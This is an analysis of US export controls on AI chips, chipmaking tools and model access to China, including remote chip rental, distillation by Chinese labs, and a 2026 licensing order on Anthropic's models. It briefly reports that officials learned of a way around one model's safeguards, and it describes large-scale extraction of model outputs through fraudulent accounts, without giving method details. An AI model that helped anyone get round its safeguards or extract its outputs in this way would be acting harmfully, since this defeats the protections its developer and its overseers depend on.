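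The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay at their licensed locations. Tracking would help with chips that disappear from a data center, but not with chips that stay in Malaysia while a lab in Beijing uses them remotely.

### Rented chips

Without importing any chips, a Chinese lab can send its data and code to a data center abroad, train a model there and download the result. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek was renting A100s soon after the 2022 rule, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for organizations that cannot buy the chips.

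American law was poorly suited to stopping remote chip rental, because export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross borders, and renting a chip remotely doesn't move it across one. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The Senate had not passed the bill by November, when the department acted without the new law.

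The November rule controls exports of the chips instead of the rental service. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting outright. It also requires licenses for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts American-owned companies that report their shipments.

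Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what "significant" means. Officials score a chip by multiplying its arithmetic speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data center needs a license once the chips serving these customers score more than 12 million in total. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a large job among several small sites.

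Two features could weaken the rule. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a model. Data centers that already served Chinese companies also have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so it is too early to measure how much compute Chinese labs will lose.

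### What the denial has done to Chinese labs

Chinese labs have complained of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, after its models became famous, DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it had too few servers. That November, Tencent told investors it would spend less on equipment than planned, partly because it could not get enough AI chips. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute, and said that serving customers used up most of his team's.

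A lab can use a shortage as an excuse, and American labs also run short of compute when demand jumps. Tencent's statement is harder to dismiss because it concerned money the company had meant to spend. The same is true of a December 2025 paper in which DeepSeek attributed its new model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to using less compute in training.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute but doubts that this will hold back their models. It points out that DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on data generated by other models. It argues that better methods are becoming a substitute for better chips.

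DeepSeek is a poor test of that view, though. It trained the model behind its 2025 success on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first rule. The model shows what a skilled lab could do with good chips that the rule failed to block, not what it could do without them. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could use them on many more chips. Efficiency helps a lab with few chips catch up only if it is better than its rivals at finding such methods, or if extra chips stop improving models much.

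The gap between the best Chinese and American models has averaged seven months and has not clearly widened under the controls. That could mean the controls had no effect, or that they kept Chinese labs from catching up. Chinese labs could also have made up for much of the lost access to chips through weaker legal chips, smuggling, renting and distillation. There is no comparison group of Chinese labs with free access to chips, so the evidence that the controls reduced compute is much stronger than the evidence that they delayed models.

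### Adding up a rival's compute

A simple formula shows how chip denial and tool denial work over time:

next year's compute = 0.75 × this year's compute + imports + domestic output.

The 0.75 means that a quarter of the rival's compute wears out or goes out of use each year. In the example below, all the numbers are invented. The rival starts with 100 units of compute, imports 40 a year and makes 10 in the first year.

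In this example, if the seller refuses chips but supplies tools, imports drop to zero and domestic output grows by 60% a year. If it refuses tools but supplies chips, imports stay at 40 and domestic output grows by 10% a year. If it refuses both, imports drop to zero and domestic output grows by 10% a year.

| Year | Deny chips, domestic output +60% | Deny chips, domestic output +20% | Deny tools, domestic output +10% | Deny both, domestic output +10% |
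|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 125 | 85 |
| 3 | 85 | 71 | 161 | 68 |
| 5 | 144 | 74 | 185 | 63 |
| 6 | 213 | 80 | 195 | 63 |
| 8 | 514 | 103 | 212 | 68 |

If the rival's chipmakers grow 60% a year, chip denial leaves the rival with less compute than tool denial for five years and more from the sixth. By year eight the rival has 514 units under chip denial and 212 under tool denial. If they grow 20% a year, chip denial leaves the rival with less compute in all eight years. A seller choosing between the two therefore has to judge how fast the rival's chipmakers could grow with good tools and no foreign competition. Shortages of memory, engineers or working dies could keep growth near 20%.

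Denying imports of 40 units a year can never leave the rival more than 160 units short. A quarter of its chips go out of use each year, so once the shortfall reaches 160, a year's imports would only have replaced the 40 missing units that would have gone out of use. In growth theory, this is a level effect. If domestic output would have grown 60% a year even with chips on sale, chip denial leaves the rival 32% below its likely path after one year, 52% below after three and only 22% below after eight. Tool denial slows growth, so the shortfall it causes keeps rising, from 81 units in year five to 446 in year eight.

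The example makes chip denial look weaker than it probably is, because it keeps imports constant. Foreign chips improve every year, so even a rival that bought the same number would import more compute each year. If imports would have grown by 30% a year, chip denial with 60% domestic growth would remain the tighter policy until year ten instead of year six.

Leaks weaken the denial. If the rival can smuggle or rent 15 units a year, it has 54 more by year eight. In the case with 20% growth, that raises its compute from 103 to 157, so the leak adds about as much compute as its chipmakers produced over the last two years. When the seller denies both chips and tools, the rival has 68 units in year eight, less than it started with, and the same leak would nearly double its compute.

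The rival might also keep its chips longer if it could not replace them. If it retired only a tenth of them each year instead of a quarter, it would have more compute under either policy, and chip denial with 60% growth would remain the tighter policy until year seven.

China's real position doesn't match any of the columns. Since 2022 the United States has denied it many chips and some tools, but China has still obtained some of both. By the estimates above, Huawei's output of AI chips will nearly double in 2026, which is faster than the 60% growth in the example, but much of that growth relies on foreign memory that China may not be able to replace.

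### Selling chips to keep a rival dependent

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales preserve American influence. Huang told the Senate that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia chips would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to change suppliers, so each sale makes the next one more likely. Nvidia's sales also take orders away from Huawei, which was part of Khan and Flynn's case for selling chips.

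Dependence could also let the seller threaten to cut off chips. Suppose the seller denies tools and sells chips for eight years, as in the table, then stops selling chips as well. The rival's compute falls from 212 to 159 in two years. Losing a quarter of its compute that quickly would be painful, so the threat might win concessions. But 159 is still about twice the 78 units the rival would have had if the seller had refused both from the start. For this influence to justify the sales, it would have to matter more to the seller than the extra compute the rival gained.

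The main objection to selling chips is the extra compute it gives the rival. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales improve China's ability to build frontier models. When Khan and Flynn wrote, AI was a small part of the chip business, and selling chips did not obviously help a rival in a race. Compute now limits how large a model a lab can train and how many people can use it. If advanced AI becomes decisive within a few years, selling chips gives the rival compute when it matters most, and the influence gained in return comes too late. If AI's importance grows more slowly, the rival's long-term dependence is worth more.

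The argument also assumes that foreign sales would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. That isn't true now, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If Nvidia sold China another 100,000 H200s, Huawei would probably still sell everything it made. The argument will be stronger once China has enough memory and its factories have chips left over, because Huawei might then lose orders.

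Beijing can also keep Chinese companies from becoming dependent on American chips. In 2025 it discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed sales again, and in 2026 it held back H200 imports even though they were short of compute. Chinese vendors already supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025. The American government therefore cannot keep Huawei short of customers just by allowing Nvidia to sell.

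American policy has also made dependence less attractive to Chinese companies. They bought H800s for less than a year before the United States stopped the sales, and H20 sales stopped and restarted within about three months. A company that expects another reversal has a reason to buy Huawei chips even when Nvidia's are better and available. The dependence argument relies on a stable supply, which Congress and several presidents would have to support, and Congress is moving the other way. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expects to pass by the end of 2026, would lock in the ban on selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

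Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, says that American officials were betting that "time and innovation" were on their side while China raced to replace American technology. Denying chips gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but in the worked example this does the seller little harm until the rival's factories can grow quickly. Because how soon they can do so depends largely on the tools, a seller that refuses chips has more reason to refuse the machines that make them.

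## Denying access to AI models

A Chinese lab that cannot buy American chips can still benefit from them by paying for online access to models that American labs train and run on them. American labs and officials have tried to block this access too, but with less success than they have had with chips.

### Weights, services and know-how

Model denial can mean withholding a model's weights, access to use it, or the know-how to train it. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces. A rival that gets them needs only enough chips to run the model. It can retrain the model for its own purposes and keep it forever.

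Most American labs keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead. Customers send requests to the lab's data centers, often through a programming interface (API), and get back text or computer code. The lab can close an account at any time, but it can't take back weights that someone has already copied.

To train such a model, a lab needs know-how, such as which data to collect and how to keep thousands of chips working on one job. Some of it is tacit, but much of it spreads as researchers change jobs, publish papers and work out what competitors did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models take to match the first closed model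 of a generation has halved with each generation.

### What the United States has refused

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is about 25 times the computation Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. The rule would probably have changed little for China, because the leading American labs were not selling their weights there.

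OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by companies from China or other countries it doesn't support, wherever they operated. Chinese developers got around such bans through resellers that hid who the customer was. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

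The US government went much further on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected customers. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

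Lutnick feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

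Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

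The order rested on a new reading of the law. Commerce had written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July the head of US export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that such letters did not need sign-off from other departments. He added that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

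The order was meant to prevent misuse, not to slow Chinese labs, and it did little to slow them. Anthropic already refused Chinese-owned customers, so the users who lost access were mostly in the United States and friendly countries. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defense. They advise smaller countries to protect themselves partly by using open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Denying access broadly may therefore lead third countries to use the rival's models.

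### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and uses its answers to train a weaker model, the student. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

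Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described it as training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible answer. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a model's API does not reveal enough to do this, so today's version is closer to learning from worked examples.

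Distillation does not take much text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax got 150–400 billion tokens from Claude, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. But a student model is usually less capable than its teacher, and the gap is larger for smaller students. The table compares R1 with four students built on Qwen models.

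| Model | Active parameters | Competition math (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On an easier math test, the three larger student models scored 93–94%, close to R1's 97%. Distillation can therefore pass on a narrow skill almost completely while losing much of the teacher's broader ability, so a few tests can make a student look more capable than it is.

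Distillation also makes up for some of the compute a lab lacks. Epoch AI guesses that it can narrow a tenfold gap in compute by "several times" but not close it. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. A lab with a tenth as much is then a year behind. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, the lab is only about five months behind, and ending distillation would set it back about seven months. If distillation only doubles the effectiveness of its compute, the setback is less than four months. Either setback is a level effect, meaning a one-time delay and not a lasting reduction in the lab's rate of progress.

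### How much of China's progress it explains

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. In November the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

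Some of the agencies' details are hard to interpret. They listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had used to train R1 and the earlier V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so data from it could only have gone into later updates. They also reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only shortly before the June order, and Kimi K3 came out on July 16, so that data probably went into the last stages of training. A list of the models a company copied from doesn't show how much worse its own model would have been without them.

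China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry also attacked the regional limits in American labs' user agreements, according to the fuller Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026).

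Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have based products on Chinese models. But Chinese labs publish those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic limit how others can use their models' output to build competitors.

American officials and Chinese developers disagree about how important distillation is. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

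Lambert's reading of Anthropic's February figures suggests that the benefit of distillation varies by company. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude, which he thinks would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million, but he still doubts that distillation was crucial for any of the three.

Beren (2026), who works at the American AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that labs use distilled answers mostly to get a model started, and that the largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its own successes. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for its own. DeepSeek showed that it could train a reasoning model without borrowed examples, though less efficiently.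 Chinese labs could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, which is slower and more expensive than distillation.

Beren has a stake in the question because Zyphra also distills other companies' models, and so do American officials who want tighter controls. But Lambert and Epoch AI agree that a lab has to do the reinforcement learning itself, which takes compute, so distillation probably doesn't explain most of the stronger Chinese labs' progress. It may explain much of the progress of labs with little compute of their own. The newsletter Interconnect expects that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent Chinese labs more than large technology companies.

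American labs have begun to make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic changed its service to make it harder for users to extract a model's reasoning (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). By late November, Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay to both the labs' new defenses and the new limits on renting chips abroad. Because the two came within weeks of each other, nobody can yet tell how much of the delay each caused. Moonshot forecasts that its major releases may come twelve months apart instead of six, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast is for a case in which Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, so it does not measure the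 effect of losing American models' answers.

### What open weights leave to deny

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, a government can no longer deny that model to a rival, so it can withhold only the capabilities that closed models have beyond the best open models. For this reason, the 2025 rule on weights exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. One of the models that the American agencies accused Moonshot of distilling was GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

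The size of that difference depends on the task. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 measured, among other things, how often a model could exploit known flaws in a web browser's code to run any program. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get all of that ability. But Kimi K3 was among the best models in the world at writing fast code for AI chips, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

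Chinese labs now publish the strongest open models. The House committee considers this a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and found that American businesses already use the models widely. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, American firms would lose access to models they use, but the labs themselves would not.

### Answers without the method

Like the Soviet engineers who copied American chips, a lab that distills a model doesn't learn how to make the next one. The copy usually trails its source, because even a lab that understood a competitor's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the competitor kept working. Distillation also doesn't reveal which experiments the competitor tried and abandoned. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could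 leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

But Chinese labs do much of their own experimenting. MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that most of their research compute went to work other than final training runs. If copying had let them skip experiments, they should have put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax's share was larger than Z.AI's, so copying may have saved it some work.

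A model trained on another model's answers can also surpass it. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Examining a chip under a microscope reveals little about how to make chips, whereas developers can use a model's answers to train the next model. A capable model can also write the programs that train its successor.

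### Models that help build models

An AI model that does useful work in an AI lab is a capital good. It resembles a lathe more than an AI chip does, because it can help make other models, as a lathe can help make other lathes. Denying a rival such a model could therefore slow the rival's growth, as denying it machine tools does in Feldman's formula.

Chinese labs already use American models to help develop their own software. American agencies reported that MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyze and improve their code. This is ordinary use rather than distillation, because it doesn't require the lab to train a model on Claude's answers.

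The clearest measurements concern software that runs on AI chips. KernelBench, the test on which Kimi K3 did so well, measures whether a model can write programs for standard AI calculations that are both correct and faster than the usual ones. Faster programs let a lab do more computing with the same chips, which matters most to a lab that cannot buy more. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve programs, had made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

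That gain was small and came from models that are now well out of date. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that labs' advantage from using their own best models in research was "noticeable but not game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years.

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a coming AI chip, so models can help design chips. In toolmaking, models could help with the parts of a lithography machine that depend on calculation, such as simulating its optics or correcting alignment errors. They would probably help less with polishing its mirrors or keeping its light source stable, which engineers learn largely by working with the equipment. So far, models look more clearly like capital goods for AI research than for toolmaking.

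An example with invented numbers shows how denying access to models could widen a rival's gap. Suppose every lab's models would improve by 10 points a year on a scale like Epoch AI's without AI's help, and by 15 with help from the best American models. A rival 8 points behind would improve by only 13.5 points a year using its own weaker models. If it can use the American models, the gap stays at 8 points, or about six months. If it cannot, the gap grows by 1.5 points a year and reaches 15.5 points, or about a year, after five years.

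The result depends on how much worse the rival's own models are at research. If those models raised the rival's progress to 14.5 points a year, the gap would be only 10.5 points after five years. Kimi K3's results on chip code suggest that the difference between the models may already be small for some research tasks. If the rival's models became less useful relative to the leader's as the gap widened, the gap would grow faster than in the example.

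To have this effect, a denial would have to stop ordinary use as well as distillation, and ordinary use is harder to stop. A lab can look for accounts that send millions of unusual requests, but an engineer in Beijing who asks a model to fix a bug looks like any other customer. American labs could keep their strongest models to themselves, which Epoch AI expects would make it hard for others to keep up by distillation, but the labs would lose revenue that helps pay for the next model.

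A lab also needs chips to use models as researchers. A rival with a model as good as the leader's but a tenth of the compute could run only about a tenth as many copies. If models come to do much of AI research, denying a rival chips would limit its research even if denying it models failed.
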